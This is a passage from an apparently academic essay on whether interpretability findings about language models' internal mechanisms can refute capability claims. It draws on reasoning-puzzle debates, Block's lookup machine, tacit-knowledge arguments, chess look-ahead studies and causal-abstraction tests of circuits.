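In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. Lawsen pointed out that with a three-person boat, no solution exists for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted those cases as failures. Not solving an unsolvable puzzle doesn't show a lack of competence. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and replied that models already failed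 with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' tests. It reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. This puzzle has a simple solution, in which one pair stays in the boat and takes the others over one pair at a time. But that takes 197 crossings, so a long answer alone was not enough to make the model fail. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

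### Errors over long tasks

The Hanoi experiments can't easily separate planning a solution from carrying it out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed an addition task that requires almost no planning. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. The models then received words one at a time and had to keep a running total. If "apple" stood for 17 and "grape" for −4, the total after both words would be 13.

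If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is about

H = ln s / ln p

With s at one half, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a task of 69 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time can complete 693. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish.

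But the models' accuracy on each step wasn't constant. Qwen3-32B, answering without a chain of thought, was almost perfect on the first word, but more than half of its runs contained a mistake after 15 words. Sinha and colleagues suspected that models become more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. To test this, they rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen proportion of wrong totals, then measured accuracy on the 100th word. The more wrong totals the history contained, the worse the models did. With a fully correct history, very large models were almost perfect.

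This supports the defence much better than the output limit did, because the researchers controlled the interfering factor directly and removing it restored most of the lost accuracy. Correcting the earlier totals didn't give the answer away, because they counted a step as right if the model correctly added the new number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. The models could still add the next number, but the wrong totals made them less reliable at it.

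The explanation doesn't carry over easily to the Tower of Hanoi. The first wrong move in a list has no wrong moves before it, although the chain of thought that led to the list may contain some. Sinha and colleagues also found that wrong totals no longer affected the Qwen3 models when they used a chain of thought, and the models in the Hanoi experiments used one too.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that failures on long tasks shouldn't count as an inability to reason. That is reasonable if "reason" means finding a suitable plan. But a model with a high enough error rate on each step can't do the long task, whatever causes the errors. It also isn't always clear that such errors come from interference with the algorithm. A network that always picks the most probable token has no random noise that could explain its errors, and the same weights produce its right and wrong steps. A defender therefore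 has to identify a separable cause, such as the wrong totals in the record, before calling the rest of the system competent.

### Which system is under assessment

The same model can pass or fail depending on what else counts as part of the system. Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Lawsen, for his part, asked several models to write a program that would print the solution to a 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing its 32,767 moves. Together with Shojaee and colleagues' results, these give three different verdicts on models from 2025 or earlier:

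| System | Longest list of numbers added | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Model answering immediately | No more than 6 for the largest models tested | Not tested in one forward pass |
| Model with a chain of thought | 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 2,176 for GPT-5 | Collapse from about 7 to 9 discs |
| Model that writes a program, with a computer to run it | Not tested, but a correct program has no practical limit | High accuracy with 15 discs, in a small number of trials |

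These results don't contradict each other, because each is about a different system. By the formula above, GPT-5's result with a chain of thought corresponds to an error on about one step in 10,000.

Shojaee and colleagues object to letting models use programs. They compare it to a student using software in an integration exam that is meant to test the student's understanding. Programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi are also common, so a model could reproduce one from its training data. Lawsen sees the programs as evidence that the models understood the solution and that the experiment had tested how well they could type out the moves.

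The third condition helps to settle this. People who multiply long numbers on paper get credit for multiplying because the paper only stores the digits, whereas a calculator would do the multiplying for them. A chain of thought is like the paper, since the model itself produces every token in it. A program is a mixed case. To write a program that adds two numbers, a model needs only a plus sign, and the computer supplies the algorithm. To write one that solves the Tower of Hanoi, the model has to supply the recursive procedure, and the computer carries it out. Lawsen's test therefore supports the claim that the models could state a correct algorithm, but not the claim that they could follow it for eight discs.

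That distinction may not matter to someone who only needs the right moves. A company that always runs a model with a code interpreter can reasonably assess the two together, just as Mohsenvand's claim of perfect addition was about a small model and its worksheet. But what counts as part of the system has to be decided before the test. A defender who adds an interpreter after a model has failed changes the claim, as does one who drops the failed inputs from the domain, or a critic who removes a tool the system always has. The same applies to smaller forms of help, such as labels that match up the digits of a sum.

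These old failures are a poor guide to current models. The Hanoi results come from models released in 2025 or earlier and don't show how many discs a 2026 model can handle. Mohsenvand's test gives more recent evidence on long sums. GPT-6.1 Sol got only three of the 40 longest sums wrong, and those 40 sums have 26,000 columns in all. If each wrong sum came from a single slip, the model made about one slip for every 8,700 columns.

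Even given that rate, three wrong answers can't establish that GPT-6.1 Sol knows how to add and occasionally slips. *Competence (2010)*, a short comment on a debate in psychology, argues more generally that errors alone don't reveal where a competence ends. A tester could rerun each of the three sums many times. Slips should be rare and turn up in different columns, whereas a faulty rule should keep producing the same wrong digit in the same place. If the mistakes recurred, the tester could then change the digits around that column to find out which pattern causes them.

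## Capability terms that say how the result is reached

People would still say that a calculator adds if they learned that it reaches its correct sums by an unusual method. But some capability terms depend on the method. A chess program that "searches ahead" is supposed to consider future positions, so a program that picked equally good moves from a stored list wouldn't be searching. Premise 1 of the immunity argument is that a capability claim states only a function, a domain and an error rate. If some capability terms also describe how a system reaches its results, a finding about mechanism can refute claims that use them even when every output is right.

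### A machine that looks up its replies

The best-known example comes from the American philosopher Ned Block. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. Block imagines a machine that works like this:

1. Programmers list every string of sentences that people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the list is finite.
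2. They keep only the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly.
3. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. When the user types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.

The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

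In Block's view, many mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, though the lookup list can't. Block also imagines Martians who are just like us in conversation but have very different psychological mechanisms, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful English sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives

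(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup>

possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the dispute is about what "intelligent" means, and one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Someone could repair the definition by adding that an intelligent system must avoid a search that grows exponentially. But that is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adds it has accepted Block's conclusion.

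*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the example gives no reason to include mechanism in the meaning of "intelligent". But Block's list contains a sensible reply to everything a user could type in the hour, so a critic has to find a fault in the machine's behaviour other than a bad reply.

The size of the list matters more when we want to know how a real machine works. Block's list is too large for any real machine to store, so if a machine can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, its replies are enough to rule that mechanism out. Outputs are much weaker evidence about the process when the domain is small. A table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 would take up about 13 kilobytes, so a system that gets every sum right could be either looking them up or computing them.

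Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models memorise some of their training text but can store only a limited amount, and that they also produce text that does not appear in it. The models are therefore not literally machines of Block's kind. They could still work by many other mechanisms, including some that would disappoint anyone who had called them intelligent.

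### Evans's two speakers

A capability term can partly describe the process without specifying an algorithm. In 1986 the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed a "level 1.5" between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels, which describes the information an algorithm draws on. For example, two programs might total a bill from the same price list, one going through the goods alphabetically and the other by aisle. Their algorithms differ, but they draw on the same information. A program that stored a ready-made total for every possible basket would produce the same bills from different information.

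Gareth Evans, another British philosopher, drew a similar contrast in 1981. His example is a tiny language with ten names, such as *a* for John, and ten predicates, such as *F* for "is bald", which combine to make 100 sentences. One speaker has 100 separate rules, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has 20 rules, one for each name and predicate. Both understand all 100 sentences, so testing their comprehension won't distinguish them. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) reviews the debate that followed.

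The two speakers differ in how they learn. The speaker with 20 rules could in principle learn the language from 19 sentences, ten that combine *a* with each predicate and nine that combine each of the other names with *F*. Someone who knows that *aF* means John is bald, *aG* means John is happy and *bF* means Harry is bald can work out that *bG* means Harry is happy. The speaker with 100 rules has to learn *bG* separately, like every other sentence.

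The two speakers also differ in what they lose when they forget a rule. If the speaker with 20 rules forgets the rule for *a*, ten sentences become unintelligible at once, while the other speaker can forget *aF* and still understand the remaining 99 sentences.

A defender of the immunity thesis could say that these are still differences in behaviour, and that the capability claim needs a wider domain that includes what each speaker does after a lesson or an injury. A case devised by the philosopher Martin Davies makes this reply less convincing. A speaker has 100 separate rules, one for each sentence, stored in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that two kinds of nutrient keep alive. If one kind feeds the rows and the other feeds the columns, a failed supply can wipe out all ten sentences containing *a*, as if the speaker had lost a single rule for that name. This speaker then breaks down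 in the same pattern as the speaker with 20 rules, even though their rules are different.

Davies's explanation is that the nutrients aren't sensitive to the information in the cells. To connect the causes more closely with the information, Davies adds evidence about how speakers revise what they know. This evidence is also meant to distinguish a speaker with 20 rules from one with 21, where the extra rule covers how any name combines with any predicate. (Davies's 1987 article is subtitled "can a 5% difference matter?") A speaker with 21 rules could change the meaning of all 100 sentences by revising that extra rule, but a speaker with 20 would have to revise the rules for all ten predicates.

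*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* argues that revision may not solve the problem, because some other arrangement like the nutrients might also produce the right pattern of revision. It also argues that the speaker's relation to these rules isn't any kind of knowledge, since a speaker may have no grasp of them. These are good reasons to be careful with the word "knows". But the two speakers would still draw on different information, and if Davies's case is possible, their pattern of breakdown may not reveal that difference.

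### From Davies to language models

Davies used the term "tacit knowledge" for rules that a system doesn't state explicitly but that describe the causes of its behaviour. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's three conditions for tacit knowledge to language models:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- Causal systematicity: when several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a common internal mechanism produces them all. For example, one mechanism handles every question about where the Eiffel Tower is.
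- Syntactic structure: inputs that belong together share a physical property that engages this mechanism.

Davies thought networks that spread each concept over many units would fail the last condition. The word "coffee" produces slightly different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases may have no property in common. Budding replies that a transformer gives related inputs similar vectors, and that this similarity is enough for the same mechanism to process them.

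Budding may concede more than necessary. A transformer normally gives the same token the same starting vector wherever it appears, and the vectors diverge only as later layers add context. The weaker condition is needed mainly for different descriptions of the same thing, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the most famous tower in Paris".

Budding's evidence for a common mechanism comes from experiments in which Meng and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J, changing weights in one of its MLPs so that the model would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The new location usually appeared in answers to reworded prompts as well, while unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. If GPT-J had stored a separate answer for each wording, the edit should have affected only the wording it targeted.

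Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to other wordings or affected unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues found that edits worked about as well in other layers as in the one where tracing had located the fact, so an edit might override the original answer without changing the part of the network it came from. The experiments show that differently worded questions pass through some shared part of the network, but they are weaker evidence that the original fact was stored there.

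On this account, a model that answered every question about the Eiffel Tower correctly would still lack tacit knowledge of the tower's location if each answer had an independent cause. A finding about mechanism could then refute the claim that the model has this knowledge, even if all its answers were correct.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a separate program that explores possible continuations, so the engine as a whole searches ahead by design. It is less obvious whether the network does so on its own, because it can suggest a good move in a single forward pass and might only be recognising familiar patterns.

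Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so its activations can be examined square by square. They used puzzles in which the best first move depends on what happens later, such as a sacrifice that gains an advantage only after the opponent has replied.

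In the main experiment, the researchers patched one square's activations with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much the network's support for the correct first move fell. Patching the square where the third move of the solution would land (the network's own next move after the opponent's reply) often reduced that support far more than patching most other squares. The researchers also found attention heads that move information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line.

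The patching is stronger evidence than the probe because it shows that, in these puzzles, something about a future move affects the network's choice of the present one. But Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles that call for looking ahead, so the results don't show that the network chooses all its moves this way.

Looking ahead also differs from searching, which usually means comparing several possible continuations. A network could look ahead along one promising line and ignore the others. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, reports evidence that the network considers more than one line and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly from position to position.

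If the results had shown that no information about later moves influenced the first one, the claim that the network looks ahead would have been false, even though it would still have solved the same puzzles and the claim that it finds the best move would still have been true.

### Grammar and degrees of understanding

"Knows the grammar" is harder to classify. A common test checks whether a language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will choose "is", so an ordinary test of outputs reveals this shortcut. Millière and Buckner also describe models that were trained only on text in which the subject and verb are next to each other, but still chose the right verb when many words separated the two.

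If knowing the grammar just means preferring grammatical sentences, such results are enough. On Chomsky's view, competence includes a set of rules, so what the model uses to form those preferences also matters. Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations and found that its verbs agreed with their subjects less reliably. If the erasure had removed all that information without affecting agreement, the model would have been choosing the right verbs on some other basis. That would count against the claim that it knows the agreement rule, but not against the claim that it chooses the right verbs.

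Beckmann and Queloz explicitly treat "understanding" as a term that implies something about how a result is reached. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model has inside it.

**Conceptual understanding** requires features that bring together different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers set this feature to ten times its maximum activation and asked the model about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes and doesn't just accompany mentions of the bridge.

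State-of-the-world understanding requires a model to connect features in ways that correspond to facts, such as linking Michael Jordan to basketball, and to keep track of changes in those facts. Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that captures the rule behind many separate facts, so that the model no longer depends on memorising them.

The network that learned addition modulo 113 is an example of the last kind. It gave the same answers to its training sums before and after it developed the clock algorithm, but by Beckmann and Queloz's standard it had gained principled understanding, which a complete table of answers would lack.

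Their account applies to particular tasks, not to a whole model, because one model can use a general circuit for some tasks and rules of thumb for others, or combine them. Borderline cases are therefore likely. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for 36 + 59 combines something like a memorised table of one-digit sums with a rough estimate of the total. This is much more compact than storing every two-digit sum, but less unified than a single rule for carrying. Someone who uses "understands" only to mean "reliably gets the right answer" will reject the whole account, since by that definition a complete table of sums counts as fully understanding addition.

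### How to test a capability term

Block's machine suggests a way to decide whether a term carries a commitment about process:

1. Fix the domain and the conditions of use, and imagine a table that gives the same output as the system for every input in that domain. The table can be as large as necessary.
2. Ask whether the term applies to the table as well. If it does, the term is silent about at least the difference between looking up an answer and working it out.
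3. If it doesn't, check that the reason isn't an expected failure on some further input. Someone who denies that a table of two-digit sums can add, because it can't handle three-digit ones, has a larger domain in mind. Extend the table to cover that domain and ask again.
4. If the term still doesn't apply, it carries a commitment about process. To find out what the commitment is, replace the table with other mechanisms that give the same outputs, and see which of them the term also excludes.

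The last step is worth trying even if the term applies to the table, because a phrase such as "adds without carrying" fits a table but excludes some other methods. Here are some likely verdicts:

| Term | Does it apply to a table with the same outputs? | Finding that would count against it even if every output were right |
|---|---|---|
| Can add two-digit numbers | Yes | None |
| Finds the best chess move | Yes | None |
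| Searches ahead | No | No information about later positions affects the choice of move |
| Plans its answer | No | Nothing the system settles in advance affects its later steps |
| Knows the grammar | Speakers disagree | The system doesn't use information about grammatical structure |
| Has principled understanding of addition | No | The system recalls each sum separately |

Where speakers disagree, as they do about grammar, someone making a claim should specify what would make it false.

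A defender of the immunity thesis could deny that "searches ahead" is a capability term, or split it into a capability (finding good moves) and a separate claim about how the system finds them. Either response protects premise 1, but the thesis then no longer covers many claims people make about AI systems, including claims that they plan or understand. Findings about mechanism can refute even a claim about adding if it specifies the method, such as the claim that Haiku adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1.

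## How far circuit findings identify the algorithm

Researchers can refute the claim that Haiku carries the 1 only if they have described its method correctly. The same applies to using a network's algorithm to refute a capability claim, because a mistaken account of the algorithm may predict errors on sums that the network gets right. Researchers therefore need a way to test whether a network runs a proposed algorithm, and to know whether other algorithms would pass the same test.

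### Swapping values between sums

The most developed test comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple description of a system captures the causes and effects in a more detailed one. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three single-digit numbers, x, y and z. Their hypothesis is that the network adds x and y, stores the result, and then adds z. The test has three steps:

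1. Write the hypothesis as an algorithm with a named intermediate value. Here s = x + y, and the answer is s + z.
2. Find a place in the network that might hold s.
3. Run the network on two inputs, copy the activations at that place from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

The network normally outputs 6 for (1, 2, 3). If a researcher replaces the activations thought to encode s, the sum of the first two numbers, with those from a run on (4, 5, 6), s should become 9 and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. This is activation patching with an exact prediction. The proposed algorithm passes if such predictions hold for every pair of inputs and every intermediate value.

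A single swap can be misleading, though. The one from (4, 5, 6) gives 12 whichever two numbers the network adds first, while one from (4, 6, 9) gives a different output for each possibility:

| What the copied activations hold | Output for (1, 2, 3) after copying from (4, 5, 6) | After copying from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

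All these networks return the same sum for every input, so testing their ordinary outputs can't distinguish them.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the same idea to define what it means for a physical system to implement an algorithm. In symbols, the requirement is

τ(Run(N<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(A<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

Here N<sub>i</sub> is the network after an intervention i, such as a swap, and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm A. The mapping τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's values. Real networks rarely match the algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

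### Many explanations of one logic gate

More than one algorithm can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Even this function can be computed in several ways. A system could check that at least one bit is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for 01 and 10.

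Méloux and colleagues studied a network small enough that they could run every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these 85 circuits as a logic gate. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with algorithms and looking for them in the network. They listed 56 logical formulas for XOR and tested two of them. Both passed every swap, and there were 159 ways to match their intermediate values to groups of neurons.

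As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but training it on more than four made no clear further difference.

These counts somewhat overstate the problem. Many of the explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons, so the 45,543 interpretations represent fewer than 45,543 distinct algorithms. XOR also has only four possible inputs (Méloux and colleagues added a little noise to them), so an exhaustive search has few ways to rule out candidates. But the problem isn't confined to XOR, because they also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

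The XOR network computes XOR under all these explanations, but how it does so is uncertain. That uncertainty matters most when a researcher argues that a network can't do something because its circuit lacks a necessary part. If 85 circuits are each sufficient, a part missing from one may be present in another, so the researcher has to show that the whole network lacks it.

Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Likewise, someone who wants to know which sums a network will get wrong may not need to choose between explanations that predict the same mistakes.

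### How freely researchers may choose the mapping

A network may spread an intermediate value over many neurons. To swap it, researchers translate the activations into new variables, make the swap, and translate the result back. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines this procedure. The procedure is reasonable, but the translation can change which algorithm the network appears to run.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example with four bits. One circuit checks whether the first two bits match, checks whether the last two match, and then compares the two results. A second circuit checks the first pair and separately computes the final answer from all four bits at once. It never stores whether the last two bits match, but the two values it does store determine this, because the last two bits match exactly when the result for the first pair equals the final answer. After a simple translation,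 the second circuit satisfies the formal test for running the first circuit's algorithm.

Philosophers have long worried that if any mapping from physical states to computational ones is allowed, almost any object counts as running almost any program. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for neural networks. If researchers may use any reversible translation, however complicated, every algorithm for a task passes the swap test on every network that does the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that some setting of each layer's activations would produce any given output. Under these assumptions, a complicated enough translation can recover the input from the activations and then pick activations that produce the output the algorithm requires.

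Sutter and colleagues found such matches even in networks that couldn't do the task, which was to finish sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a mango. Bob gave it to" with the right name. Language models with random weights can't do this, but with a flexible translation they gave the output the algorithm predicted after every swap, so the translation must have supplied the ability.

Researchers can partly guard against false matches in two ways. They can test a match on new inputs, since the flexible translation did badly when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in its training sentences. They can also allow only linear translations, which are roughly rotations of the activations. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, a linear translation came close to a perfect match only after the model had learned the task. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear translations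 can also find false matches by linking causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the value a researcher is looking for. In one of its examples, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

### Different circuits in the same language model

Two studies from 2026 looked for similar problems in language models and reached conflicting conclusions. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. After reading A B C D, some other words, and then A B C again, a model should continue with D. The researchers used the same circuit-finding program and settings for each model but varied how common the words were, which gave them 75 circuits.

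In the largest model, two circuits found with equally common words shared on average only 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either. But the circuits worked equally well on each other's test examples. Connections that appeared only in circuits for rare words helped almost as much with common words. Swapping activations between common and rare words also changed the answer as expected at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuit-finding program picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and that a difference between circuits isn't enough to show a difference in mechanism.

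Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two auditors who examined the same model would reach the same conclusion. Mahale analysed GPT-2 small on the task of choosing the right name, using 15,840 combinations of published settings, including how to ablate a component and how to score a circuit. Of these, 7,561 led to a statement about which layers do the task and how many components are involved. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

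Much of this variation came from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by which layers they were in, the conclusions still differed in 27% of pairs. Conclusions from randomly chosen circuits differed in 38% of pairs, so the discovered circuits contained some information about the model.

Mahale denies that the circuits are interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models, but those circuits were also more accurate. They were right 88% to 96% of the time on average, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79%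 to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The agreement figures therefore don't show that the circuits fail on the same examples, so the case for interchangeability rests on the other experiments.

Both studies may be right about what they measured. They used different models and tasks, and Mahale varied the settings that Bayat Makou and colleagues kept fixed. The studies also tested interchangeability in different ways. Two circuits can have the same accuracy and benefit from the same connections while making different mistakes.

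Different mistakes by two circuits don't prove that the model contains different algorithms. Researchers test a circuit by disabling the rest of the network, and disabling different parts can cause different errors. This is a problem for refuting a capability claim, because the refutation depends on predicting the model's errors, and the full network may get a sum right even if the circuit gets it wrong by itself.

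### Whether interpretability must start from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for looking inside language models are too fragile to answer the questions people most want answered, such as when to trust a model. They mainly target claims that models have beliefs, desires or intentions. Suppose a probe finds a signal that distinguishes statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. The model might believe the statements it treats as true, or merely accept them for the sake of the conversation. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, since a belief should respond to new evidence but not to what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can do this, so they recommend observing what models do across many contexts.

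They draw a parallel with neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017. Some fish sense their surroundings with a weak electric field. Researchers had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that such signals mostly come from other fish, whereas prey affects only a small area of the body. When they applied signals to small areas, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

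Friedman and Duede want severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. They think mechanistic research is worth pursuing but do not consider it the largest part of the answer.

The best reply is to accept their standard and point out that researchers may need to know the mechanism to design a severe test. For the adding network that checks only four columns for a carry, the pair of sums derived from its circuit is a severe test, while 1,000 random sums are not.

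Friedman and Duede accept that good behaviour in one context doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another, and knowing the mechanism may also help with this limitation. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether models would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input. Their predictions were more accurate when based on internal variables that affect the answer than when based on features chosen without regard to whether they affect it. The researchers still had to check their predictions against the models' answers, so the result supports using both mechanistic and behavioural evidence.

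Friedman and Duede's objection is also weaker for arithmetic than for beliefs, because the right answer to 36 + 59 is undisputedly 95, whereas researchers disagree about which behaviour would show that a model believes something.

### Predictions that rival algorithms share

A researcher who can't tell which of several algorithms a network runs may still be able to refute a capability claim. Suppose that in the network that adds three digits, the stored sum of two numbers can't exceed 15, and any larger sum is stored as 15. The researcher doesn't know which two numbers the network adds first. The possible orders lead to these outputs:

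| Input | Correct sum | If it adds x + y first | If it adds y + z first | If it adds x + z first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 9, 1) | 19 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| (1, 9, 9) | 19 | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| (9, 9, 9) | 27 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

All three accounts predict a mistake on 9 + 9 + 9, so the researcher should run that sum. An output of 24 would refute the claim that the network can add any three digits, whichever order it uses. If the output is 27, the accounts share an error, most likely about the limit of 15. To find out which order the network uses, the researcher should instead run sums for which the accounts predict different outputs, such as 9 + 9 + 1.

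All three accounts also imply that the network gets 60 of the 1,000 possible inputs (6%) wrong, although only 11 inputs are wrong on all three. If the permitted error rate is 5%, the claim that the network can add three digits is false on every account.

There may be algorithms nobody has considered that don't share the prediction. The argument from missing information that exposed the four-column network avoids this problem because it covers every algorithm the network could be running. But Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits show how many alternatives a researcher may have to rule out, even in a tiny network.
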